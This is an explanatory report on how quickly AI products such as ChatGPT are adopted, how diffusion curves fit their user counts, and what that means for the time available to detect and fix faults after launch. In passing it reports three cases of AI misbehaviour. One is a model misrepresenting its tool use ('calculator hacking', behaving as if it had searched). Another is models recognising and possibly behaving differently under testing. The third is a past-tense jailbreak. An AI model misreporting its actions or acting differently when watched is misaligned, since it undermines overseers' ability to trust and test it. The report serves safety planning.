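# How fast AI products spread and how much time that leaves to find and fix problems

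## What spreads after a launch, and what a safety response involves

Researchers usually draw the adoption of a technology by people and firms as a diffusion curve, which plots the share of a population using a product against the time since its launch. The curve tends to be S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening once few potential users remain. AI products have moved along it quickly. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million that August, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, an analysis by the AI research organisation Epoch AI.

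Fast adoption matters for safety because people find many of a product's faults only after its launch. Until someone finds and fixes a fault, it can hurt anyone who uses the product, and a fast-growing product has more users each week. Whether a fix comes in time depends on how fast use grows and how fast people can notice and correct the fault.

### Three things called adoption

"Adoption" covers first use, regular use and dependence. First use includes anyone who once typed a question into a chatbot out of curiosity. Regular use means coming back, and companies report it as weekly or monthly active users, which counts the people who used the product at least once in that week or month. Dependence begins when people have arranged their work or lives around the product, so that losing it would cause them difficulty.

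Different measures of adoption can give very different numbers. In the US surveys behind *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 45% of people aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in late 2024. Of respondents with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% had used it every workday. It assisted with between 1% and 7% of all work hours. The levels have changed since then, but someone could have used the same surveys to argue either that AI was everywhere or that it had barely arrived.

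None of those figures measures dependence, and hours of use are a poor guide to it. A lawyer who spends ten minutes a week asking a chatbot for court deadlines, and no longer checks them, depends on it more than a student who chats with it all evening. In slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related distinction between the invention of a method, the building of products from it, early adoption by individuals, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. Benchmarks measure methods, trials measure how much products help, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure adaptation. A jump in benchmark scores is therefore no evidence that the later stages have sped up.

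Which sense of "spread" matters depends on the fault. A dangerous answer to a medical question can do harm at first use, while a habit that slowly weakens a skill develops only with regular use. Dependence mostly affects the repair, because switching off a product that a hospital relies on also causes harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives this disruption as one reason problems are hard to fix after deployment.

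### A new product and a new model inside it

ChatGPT is a product, and the models inside it, such as GPT-5.1, produce its answers. OpenAI has replaced these models many times. The product spread as hundreds of millions of people each decided to try it, but a new model reaches people who already use ChatGPT.

Customers switch to new models quickly even when they choose the model themselves. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to models from many companies. In that data, nearly all paid use of models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, moves to the newest one within two months, largely because customers can plug it into existing software. In a consumer app, the company can switch everyone to a new model without users doing anything.

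A fault present at launch spreads as the product gains users, while a fault introduced by a new model starts with all of the product's existing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case from OpenAI's own records, called "calculator hacking", in which the model opened its web browser tool to do a sum and then behaved as if it had run a search. The behavior was new with GPT-5.1, when ChatGPT already had several hundred million weekly users.

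The developer's own user count can also understate how many people a fault could affect. A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one of them can carry over into every application that depends on it.

### From fault to fix

A safety response is a chain of events, and it can break at any link:

1. A fault exists at launch.
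2. Someone meets it.
3. That person, or an automated monitor, reports it.
4. Someone who sees several reports recognises a pattern.
5. Engineers find the cause.
6. They build a fix.
7. The fix reaches users.

Engineers who run online services use a shorter version of this chain. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and divides the work into detection, triage (handing the incident to the right team), diagnosis and mitigation. The standard US government cycle for computer security incidents, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adapts to AI, runs from preparation through detection and analysis to containment and recovery, and ends with a review. The chain above starts at launch because a fault can do harm for weeks before anyone treats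 it as an incident.

Links three and four are the most doubtful. In Microsoft's records, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap may close as the monitors mature, since nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview. But most of the serious incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, which a machine can measure. Only 14.5% involved bad output from the model, and Chen and colleagues note that users are often the ones who notice it. People therefore probably report more than 38.3% of the incidents that involve harmful answers.

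Some harms are spread so thinly across so many people that the developer has no signal of them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that detection then depends entirely on reports from those affected. They also find no agreement on whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. A support desk that files forty complaints about the same failure as forty separate incidents has the information it needs but misses the pattern. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, describe how one company may develop a model, another host it and a third build the application, with customers expecting each to keep their data private. The company that receives a complaint may therefore be unable to change the model.

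The *detection lag* therefore covers the first four links, from launch until the people able to act know that a problem exists. The *repair lag* covers the remaining links, from detection until a fix is in force for the people affected. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, measured in user-weeks. One user-week is one person using the product in one week. The *response window* is the time from launch until use reaches a stated level. A response is in time if detection and repair are both complete within that window.

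Suppose a cooking app wrongly tells people that boiling is enough to make home-canned beans safe, an error that can cause botulism. The app has 1 million users in its first week and gains another million every week. In week two, a user falls ill and writes to the company, but a clerk apologises and closes the ticket. At the end of week six, a doctor who has connected several cases calls the company. Engineers take two weeks to find the cause and write a fix, and the update takes two more to reach everyone's phone. The detection lag is therefore six weeks and the repair lag is four. If any user might have asked about beans, exposure is 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 million user-weeks. Of these, 21 million came before detection and 34 million after it, even though the repair took less time. If the company had decided that it could not tolerate such a fault beyond 8 million weekly users, its response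 window would have been eight weeks, and the fix would have come two weeks late.

Real cases are harder to date. The European Commission's template for reporting serious AI incidents has fields for a start date, a detection date and an end date, which are nearly enough to calculate both lags. However, Sidhu and colleagues observe that it does not define the end date, which could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Repair lag, as defined here, ends only when the fix is in force for the people affected, so a patch that has not reached them does not count.

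A fix does not have to remove the cause, however. Microsoft's on-call engineers often return a service to its previous version first and look for the underlying error later. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, while code changes made up 7.6% of the fixes. If the rollback protects users, the repair lag ends with it. The lag may never end for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because its maker cannot recall the copies.

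### Faults that testing leaves behind

Developers test their models before launch and probably should test more, but some faults appear only in wide use.

The simplest case is a failure too rare to show up reliably in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while a model in service answers billions a day. If a failure has probability p of appearing in any one conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Williams and colleagues use the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. In a billion real conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

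Both groups have tried to narrow this gap. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. With 900 queries they forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of question as the testers. Williams and colleagues partly avoid that assumption by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour followed the real ones well overall, and a retrospective check showed that the method would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. But for a later model, GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2.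 They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. Testing of this sort can find fairly common faults early, but it leaves one-in-ten-million failures for the public to encounter.

Other faults depend on who is using the product. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, or roughly 490,000 people by Bengio and colleagues' estimate. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would on average include fewer than one of them. There is no clear evidence that chatbots cause such illness, though some research suggests that they can amplify delusions in already vulnerable people. A small trial would be very unlikely to settle either question.

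Testing can also miss effects that develop slowly, and adding more testers does not make them appear sooner. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began working with it. A two-week trial would have missed this, however many clinicians it enrolled. Emotional dependence on a chatbot also takes repeated contact to develop. About 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of it.

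*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misuse from accidents by intent. A criminal who has a model write fraudulent emails, for example, wants the harm to happen. Testers try the attacks they can think of, but after launch far more people try, with more time and stronger motives to persist, and they can be inventive. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

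An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that car makers and drug companies do not have. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Drug regulators have long accepted that trials are not enough, so the US Food and Drug Administration keeps monitoring drugs after approval and can add warnings or withdraw a product. Stein and colleagues recommend this practice as a template for AI.

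### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the general problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold together, because when change is still easy, nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

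Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution. Later everyone could see the pollution, but by then so much else had been built around the car that it was hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing one means changing many.

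AI has already provided some evidence for the dilemma's claim that harms are hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that the harms of AI companions, and of chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, whereas the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised.

Collingridge thought control was still possible if people chose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and remove quickly at little expense. In other words, both the detection lag and the repair lag should be short. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot know how much to spend on it. He also thinks the choice between ignorance and helplessness is too stark, because most technologies fall somewhere between the two. For example, a forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the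 electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. Croy is right about that, but the dilemma remains in a weaker form, since a developer can plan for the kinds of failure seen in earlier chatbots but will still encounter others.

Fast adoption can partly ease the dilemma, because rare faults show up sooner. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will appear within hours in a product with a billion conversations a week, but might take years to appear in a less popular one. This helps only if someone reports the fault and someone else recognises it. Slow effects don't show up any sooner with more users. If a skill takes three months to fade, it takes three months whether ten hospitals have the tool or ten thousand, and by then the ten thousand may depend on it.

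## The equations of adoption, fitted to ChatGPT

How long a faulty tool takes to spread from ten hospitals to ten thousand depends on the shape of its diffusion curve. Researchers describe that shape with a few equations, which they have tried mostly on durable goods such as televisions and dishwashers. The equations are easy to derive and describe finished diffusions well, but they are much less good at forecasting growth that is still under way, which is what a developer needs to plan a safety response.

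### The logistic curve

Let N be the number of users at time t, and m the ceiling, the number of people who will ever adopt. Suppose that people take up a product because they see others using it, and that each user brings in new users at a rate r. With no limit on numbers, growth would be exponential: dN/dt = rN, where dN/dt stands for the number of new users per unit of time. But as the product spreads, more of the people a user talks to already have it. When a share N/m of the market has adopted, only the remaining share, 1 − N/m, can still join. The equation becomes

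dN/dt = rN(1 − N/m).

Writing F for N/m, the share of the ceiling reached so far, turns this into dF/dt = rF(1 − F). Collecting the terms in F on one side and integrating gives

ln[F/(1 − F)] = r(t − t₀), or F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

This is the logistic curve, and t₀ is when half the market has adopted the product. The product gains the most users per week at t₀, but its percentage growth rate, r(1 − N/m), is highest at the start and falls as N grows. If a product's percentage growth rate rises, its adoption isn't following a logistic curve, whatever the ceiling m.

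The quantity ln[F/(1 − F)] rises in a straight line over time, so two user counts and an assumed ceiling are enough to work out the whole curve on a pocket calculator.

### The Bass model

The logistic equation has no way to get started. If F is zero, growth is zero too, because there is nobody to imitate. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this by adding people who adopt unprompted. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models that descend from his equation:

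dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The second bracket is the share of the market that has not yet adopted. The first bracket is the rate at which those people adopt, and it has two parts. The *coefficient of innovation*, p, covers adoption that is independent of other users, for example after an advertisement or a news report. The *coefficient of imitation*, q, measures how strongly existing users influence others, and its effect grows as F rises. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic with r = q. If q is zero, everyone decides independently, and the curve is steepest at the start instead of S-shaped.

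Integrating as before, with F = 0 at launch, gives

ln[(p + qF)/(p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t,

which rearranges to

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

The number of adopters at time t is m times this. To find when adoption is fastest, multiply out the original equation to get p + (q − p)F − qF². This is largest when F = (q − p)/2q, a little short of half the market. At that value the fraction inside the logarithm simplifies to q/p, so the peak comes at

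t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q).

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, about 3.6% of the eventual users adopt in the first year. Adoption peaks after ln(0.38/0.03)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted, and by year ten 81% have. Reducing p, the rate of unprompted adoption, to 0.003 while keeping q the same delays the peak to 12.6 years and increases the time until a tenth of the market has adopted from 2.3 years to 7.1. This gives the developer nearly five extra years to find faults before the product reaches that many people. A heavily publicised launch raises p, which shortens that time.

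### Other shapes, prices and generations

Not every product grows symmetrically around its halfway point. The Gompertz curve, which goes back to a nineteenth-century actuary, replaces the logistic's braking term with a logarithm:

dN/dt = rN ln(m/N).

A Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling and then approaches the ceiling slowly, which suits a product with many late and reluctant adopters. If a product follows this curve, a forecaster who sees growth peak and assumes that half the market has adopted, as on a logistic curve, will set the ceiling about a quarter too low.

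Bass and two colleagues added prices in 1994. Their generalised model multiplies the right-hand side of the Bass equation by a factor that depends on the percentage change in price and on other variables. A falling price increases this factor, so people adopt sooner, but the ceiling on the number of adopters, m, stays the same. A fixed ceiling is reasonable for a washing machine that most households will buy eventually, but doubtful for a chatbot, because a free version brings in people who would never have paid and so raises m.

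Products also come in generations. Norton and Bass (as Langrené and colleagues set out) gave each generation its own adoption curve, with users moving from the old product to the new one. Leaving out repeat purchases, the old product has m₁F(t₁)[1 − F(t₂)] users and its successor has F(t₂)[m₂ + m₁F(t₁)], where t₁ and t₂ are the times since each launch. The successor gradually absorbs the old product's users and gains up to m₂ new ones. When OpenAI replaces the model inside ChatGPT, it can switch everyone in a day, so most of that gradual movement disappears. The new model can still bring in m₂ people who start using ChatGPT because it does something the old one could not, but nobody knows that number before the launch.

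### Fitting a curve, and the missing ceiling

To fit a curve is to find the p, q and m that bring it closest to the recorded numbers. The simplest method multiplies out the Bass equation for whole numbers of people:

new adopters per period = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N².

On a graph of new adopters against existing ones, this equation forms an arch that returns to zero at N = m. A statistician estimates the ceiling, m, by fitting an arch to the points with ordinary regression and finding where its right side reaches zero. Early data cover only the left side, so the estimate depends on how sharply a few noisy points seem to bend, and nobody can tell a slight bend from an error in the count.

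Nonlinear least squares and maximum likelihood are better methods than ordinary regression. The first finds the values that minimize the squared errors, and the second finds those that make the observed counts most probable. *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) reports that ordinary regression has the worst reputation of the three and that researchers disagree about which of the other two is best. All three are unreliable early in a diffusion, when there are few observations.

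No statistical method can fully fix this, because curves with very different ceilings are nearly identical at first. Suppose two products each have 10 million users and the same r of 10% a month, but one has a ceiling of 200 million and the other 2 billion. After six months they have 17.5 million and 18.1 million users, a difference that rounding would hide in most published figures. After three years they have 132 million and 311 million, and after five years 191 million and 1.3 billion. An observer can tell them apart with confidence only once the product with the lower ceiling has slowed down.

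Richer data can improve forecasts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used records of individual homes in and around Austin, Texas, including their value, their electricity use, and whether and when the owners installed solar panels. In its model, every household without panels decides each quarter whether to install now or wait, weighing the rebate, the expected savings and the number of neighbours who already have panels. This model forecast installations outside the data used for fitting with less error than a Bass curve fitted to total installations.

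Home solar was a hard case for the Bass curve. Only about 7% of US homes had panels at the end of 2025, so there was little sign of where adoption would level off. In the paper's simulations, households also hurry to install just before a rebate expires, and a smooth curve can't reproduce that rush. The household model also outperformed two other models of household decisions, including a version of itself in which nobody thinks ahead. The comparison is therefore as much evidence for using detailed data and modeling households as forward-looking as it is evidence against the Bass curve. Outsiders forecasting a chatbot's adoption have no comparable records of who adopted it and why.

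Forecasters can still borrow from other products. In Maier and Scherer's Bayesian approach, they start with a *prior*, a spread of plausible values for p, q and m based on similar technologies and expert judgement. Each new observation shifts the spread towards the values that would have made that observation likely, so a poor prior matters less as data come in. Maier and Scherer also add random disturbances, which are larger when many people are adopting, and simulate many possible futures. They test the method on battery electric cars in Germany. The resulting range of paths shows the uncertainty better than a single line would, but early on it mostly reflects the choice of similar products. Forecasts for electric cars can draw on decades of comparable purchases, but it is much less obvious which products resemble a chatbot.

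### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI announces ChatGPT's weekly users in round numbers and at irregular intervals. The main figures are these, with the average monthly growth since the row above:

| Date | Weekly users | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 9% |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 11% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 4% |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 2% |
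| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | over 10% |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 0% |

The 100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Willison (2025) noted it in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, during a keynote at which Altman also gave a figure of over 800 million for October 2025. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, dates the 100 million to November 2023 and reports 200 million for August 2024. The 300 million figure, for December 2024, is from *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a compilation by the marketing firm Superlines. The figure for early August 2025 is from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said the product was on track for 700 million, up from 500 million at the end of March. Willison (2025) reproduced his statement. Turley's figure is lower than Epoch AI's "nearly 800 million" for the same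 month. OpenAI announced the 900 million figure in late February, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) covered it.

The one-billion figure is less certain than it looks. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI said that its models reached more than a billion active users, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* explains that this count included users of its coding tool Codex and another product, ChatGPT Work. A week later OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) mentioned more than 1 billion people using ChatGPT but did not say how often they used it. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, OpenAI did not confirm until 8 September that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in mid-August.

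Three weeks after that confirmation, Altman put the number at 1.2 billion, Rocha (2026) reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. OpenAI's wording, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", leaves some doubt about whether it was counting the same thing as in August. In early December, Faisal (2026) still gave the figure as about 1.2 billion in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

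A weekly user is also not always a separate person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics. The study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person could be counted twice if they had two accounts, or if they had no account and used both a phone and a laptop. It is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors in its public totals. If it did so partway through the series, some of the apparent growth comes from the change in counting method.

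The sources disagree on ChatGPT's user count for December 2025. Superlines gives more than 800 million. Muppidi, in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*, puts it just short of 900 million, and ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* says OpenAI later gave 900 million for that month. A figure of 850 million is a fair midpoint, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced it.

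OpenAI had better data than any of these outlets and still overestimated how fast ChatGPT would grow. It had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that number about seven months late, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

### Single curves against the record

A forecast made at the end of 2024 from only the first two rows of the table is very sensitive to their dates. Use had tripled in 13 months, or 8.8% a month. The simplest model, in which that growth continues without limit, predicts about 830 million users for December 2025, well inside the range of reports for that month. If the 300 million figure had been for January 2025 instead, the same calculation would have given 710 million, which is almost 120 million lower and clearly too low.

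By August 2026, the exponentials were too high. ChatGPT had about 1 billion users that month, but the exponential through the first two points gives 1.6 billion. An exponential through 300 million in December 2024 and an assumed 850 million in December 2025 gives 1.7 billion, or 1.8 billion if the 300 million is again dated to January 2025.

Growth had to slow at some point, so the obvious next step is to fit a logistic curve. The data available at the end of 2025 were not enough to determine its ceiling. If ChatGPT had 850 million users that December, it had grown slightly faster in 2025 than in the year before, and no logistic curve passes through all three points. If it had 800 million, the logistic curve through the points has a ceiling of about 10 billion users, which is more than the number of people alive.

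The forecaster therefore has to assume a ceiling. Here are the results of drawing a logistic through the counts for December 2024 and December 2025 under several assumptions, again with 850 million for the later date:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for August 2026 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion | 0.97 billion | 0.98 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 1.08 billion | 1.10 billion |
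| 1.5 billion | 1.20 billion | 1.23 billion |
| 2.0 billion | 1.32 billion | 1.37 billion |
| None | 1.70 billion | 1.86 billion |
| *Announced* | *1.0 billion* | *1.2 billion* |

With a ceiling of 1.2 billion, the August forecast is only 8% too high. (The forecast is 1.09 billion if the 300 million dates from January.) But in this model, use should then have approached the ceiling slowly, and it actually got there about a month later. A ceiling of 1 billion gives a better forecast for August but makes the September figure impossible, while a ceiling of 1.5 billion is nearly right for September but 20% too high for August. A forecaster in December 2025 would also have had no reason to choose 1.2 billion, which looks natural only to someone who has seen the later announcement.

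The Bass model doesn't fit well either. With a ceiling of 1.2 billion, the Bass curve through the same two counts has a p of about 0.013 and a q of nearly 2 per year, roughly five times the q in the earlier example. It implies about 40 million weekly users in November 2023, when there were 100 million. The large q is also a problem for the Bayesian remedy. Maier and Scherer only allow values of p and q between 0 and 1, because nearly all past technologies fall in that range and because this avoids "unrealistically fast market penetration". If time is measured in years, a forecaster who used the same limits would have excluded this curve for ChatGPT before looking at the data.

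The fits still gave the wrong ceiling in mid-August 2026, even though growth had clearly slowed by then, from 11% a month to 4% and then 2%. A logistic needs such a slowdown, which is supposed to reveal the ceiling. A logistic through the counts for August 2025, February 2026 and August 2026 puts the ceiling at about 1.1 billion, and a Gompertz curve puts it only slightly higher. ChatGPT had passed both by the end of September.

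Suppose that in August 2026 OpenAI had added a feature to ChatGPT and wanted to fix its faults before the product reached 1.2 billion weekly users. Assuming 2% growth a month, the safety team would have expected to have nine months. Under the logistic with a 1.1 billion ceiling, ChatGPT would never reach 1.2 billion, so the team would have expected unlimited time. It actually had less than two months. Not knowing the ceiling matters little over short periods, as the example of the two products with 10 million users showed. The greater danger for a safety team is a sudden change in the growth rate, which none of these equations predicts.

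The flat count since late September is weak evidence for a ceiling of 1.2 billion. The same inference in August would have been wrong within weeks, and rounding could hide growth of several per cent.

### Assumptions that AI products break

All the curves above except the generational one describe a fixed product. ChatGPT in late 2026 writes code, makes images and carries out tasks that the 2022 version could not, and each addition can attract people who had no use for it before. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, argue that older diffusion models fit AI badly for similar reasons. In their alternative, growth is logistic but the ceiling moves. A technology's ceiling rises as long as related technologies are collectively more developed than it is, so growth can flatten and then start again. This at least matches the general shape of ChatGPT's growth in 2026. However,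 the work is theoretical, and its variable can stand for performance or demand as well as users. A model with a movable ceiling can also fit almost any past series, but a forecaster would have to predict how fast the ceiling rises, which is no easier than predicting the ceiling itself.

The standard Bass model counts adopters, who never leave, whereas OpenAI reports people active in a given week, which excludes those who have stopped using ChatGPT. Langrené and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts the share of users who give up in each period and returns them to the pool of possible adopters. With the earlier values of p and q, use levels off at 54% of the ceiling if a fifth of users leave each year, and at 76% if a tenth leave. A company that halves the share of users who leave in this way can therefore raise its plateau by about 40% without expanding its market, although the weekly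 count alone would make it look as if the ceiling had risen.

Users who leave can also make the early curve misleading. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, treat the use of AI systems as the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a usefulness effect that grows. For example, a product might open with 60 million curious users and lose half of those remaining about every two months, while lasting use builds slowly towards 100 million. Total use would then fall to about 36 million in the fifth month before recovering. Data from the first months cannot reliably separate the two effects, so a product heading for 100 million users may look the same as one that will lose nearly all of them. Alpay and Alpay compared their curve with alternatives on synthetic data, and it remains unclear how often real chatbots follow this pattern.

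Fitting a single curve also treats the world as one market. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 weekly use has grown fastest, relative to its starting level, in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower levels of human development. The global count is therefore a sum of national curves that began at different times, and we can infer little about the other countries from a slowdown in those that started early. A version of the Bass model long used in marketing research has a separate ceiling for each country and would suit this case better. But it needs user counts by country, and OpenAI's report gives only growth relative to a baseline.

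Versions of the Bass model with two competing brands let one firm's presence alter the other's market. This suits game consoles, since few households buy both, but someone who has ChatGPT can easily use Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude as well. Each company will count that person, so adding up the companies' figures overstates how many people use AI. The overcount matters a good deal for a weakness that several models share, but hardly at all for a fault that affects only one product.

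Finally, p and q both describe people choosing to adopt a product. When a company builds an assistant into an app that people already have, as Meta did with Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram, many of them encounter it without choosing to. In the equations, F then starts well above zero. This removes the slow early part of the S-curve, when a developer might have found the first faults while there were few users.

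## Earlier technologies as a guide, and the record of past forecasts

When there is too little data on a product to fit a curve, a forecaster can start from how earlier products spread, which is called reference class forecasting. Similarly, someone planning a new kitchen will often get a better estimate by asking ten neighbours how long theirs took than by adding up the weeks each job should take. The method doesn't require a theory of why people adopt things, but it needs past cases that resemble the new one and a measure of adoption that means the same thing for all of them, both of which are hard to find for AI.

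### A century of household technologies

In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, Epoch AI used a chart of the share of US households that had electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and other technologies over the twentieth century. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone about six. Epoch calculated how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and fitted a line to the times for each level. The fitted time to 70% fell from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 around 2000. The time to 10% hardly changed, so nearly all of the speedup came after a technology had reached its first 10% of households.

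Extending these trend lines to 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, gives about 8 years for a new technology to reach 10% of households, 10.5 to reach 30%, 12 to reach 50% and 13 to reach 70%. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week just under 2 years after its launch, and 30% about six months after that. A safety team that relied on the household trend would have expected about four times as long as it had to find problems before 10% of Americans were using the product.

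Both sides of this comparison are rough. Epoch had no count of American users, so it multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide user total by the US share of visits to its website. In April 2024, 18% of US adults told the polling firm YouGov that they used ChatGPT at least weekly. That is about 14% of the US population even if no children used it, whereas Epoch's method gives less than 10% for the same month. ChatGPT therefore probably passed 10% earlier than Epoch calculated and took more than six months to go from 10% to 30%.

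The household data overstate how much adoption has accelerated, because Epoch kept only the technologies that reached all four levels and its data end in 2005. A technology introduced in 1905 had a century to reach 70%, while one introduced in 1985 had only 20 years. The internet was excluded for this reason. Slow technologies are therefore missing from the recent end of the chart. Epoch reports that its selection doesn't substantially change its conclusions. The selection even makes them safer in one respect, because if the true historical pace was slower than the fitted line, ChatGPT's spread was even more unusual. But the sample also leaves out technologies that never caught on, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new product is to reach 70% at all. The fitted line also can't continue for long, because at its twentieth-century slope the time to 70% would reach zero in the 2070s.

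Comparing the share of people who use ChatGPT with the share of households that had an earlier technology also makes ChatGPT's spread look slower than it was, because a household counts as soon as one member has the technology. If one adult in ten uses a chatbot, independently of their partner, 19% of two-adult households contain a user.

It may be fairer to compare a chatbot with other apps and online services, and by that standard ChatGPT's growth was fast but less exceptional. It reached 100 million users worldwide in about two months, faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix, but Epoch names the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads as services that may have grown at least as fast.

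### Generative AI beside the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, avoided the household problem by surveying individuals. Its model was the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey that produces the US unemployment rate. Interviewers for that survey had asked people since 1984 whether they used a computer for their job and at home, and since 2001 whether they used the internet. In August and November 2024, the economists asked more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 nearly the same questions about generative AI.

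Their respondents came from a survey company's online panel, which isn't a random sample of the country. They set quotas and weighted the answers to match the government survey on age, education, employment, occupation and other characteristics. A second survey through a different company gave almost the same result, 40.7% against 39.6%. But both were online, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on new technology than other people. The best check is a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access. In February 2024 it found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The economists' figure, from at least six months later, was 29%, so their survey does not seem to have overstated use by much.

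This is how the three technologies compare, with the times in the last column from the authors' summary of the August wave:

| Technology | Start of the clock | Early reading | Time to reach about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after 3 years | about 12 years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after 2 years | about 5 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 40% after 2 years | about 2 years |

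The economists later found that their questionnaire had made AI use look lower than it was. It first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the remaining questions. In an August 2025 experiment, they asked a randomly chosen group about use first. In that group, 88.4% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% of those who got the old order. Some people may have said no in the old order because they guessed it would end the survey sooner. The economists reweighted their 2024 answers to account for this, which raised the share of users from about 40% to 45%.

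The correction also changed one of their conclusions. In the February 2025 version, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, but in the published version it had spread faster. That lead depends on the order of two questions, so it is too small to rely on. In 2026 the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still described generative AI and the PC as spreading equally fast.

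Outside work, AI clearly spread faster than the PC. Before the correction, 34% of people used generative AI outside their jobs after two years, whereas 5% used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC. This difference accounts for almost all of AI's overall lead over the PC, and cost is an obvious explanation. A home computer was expensive in 1984, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

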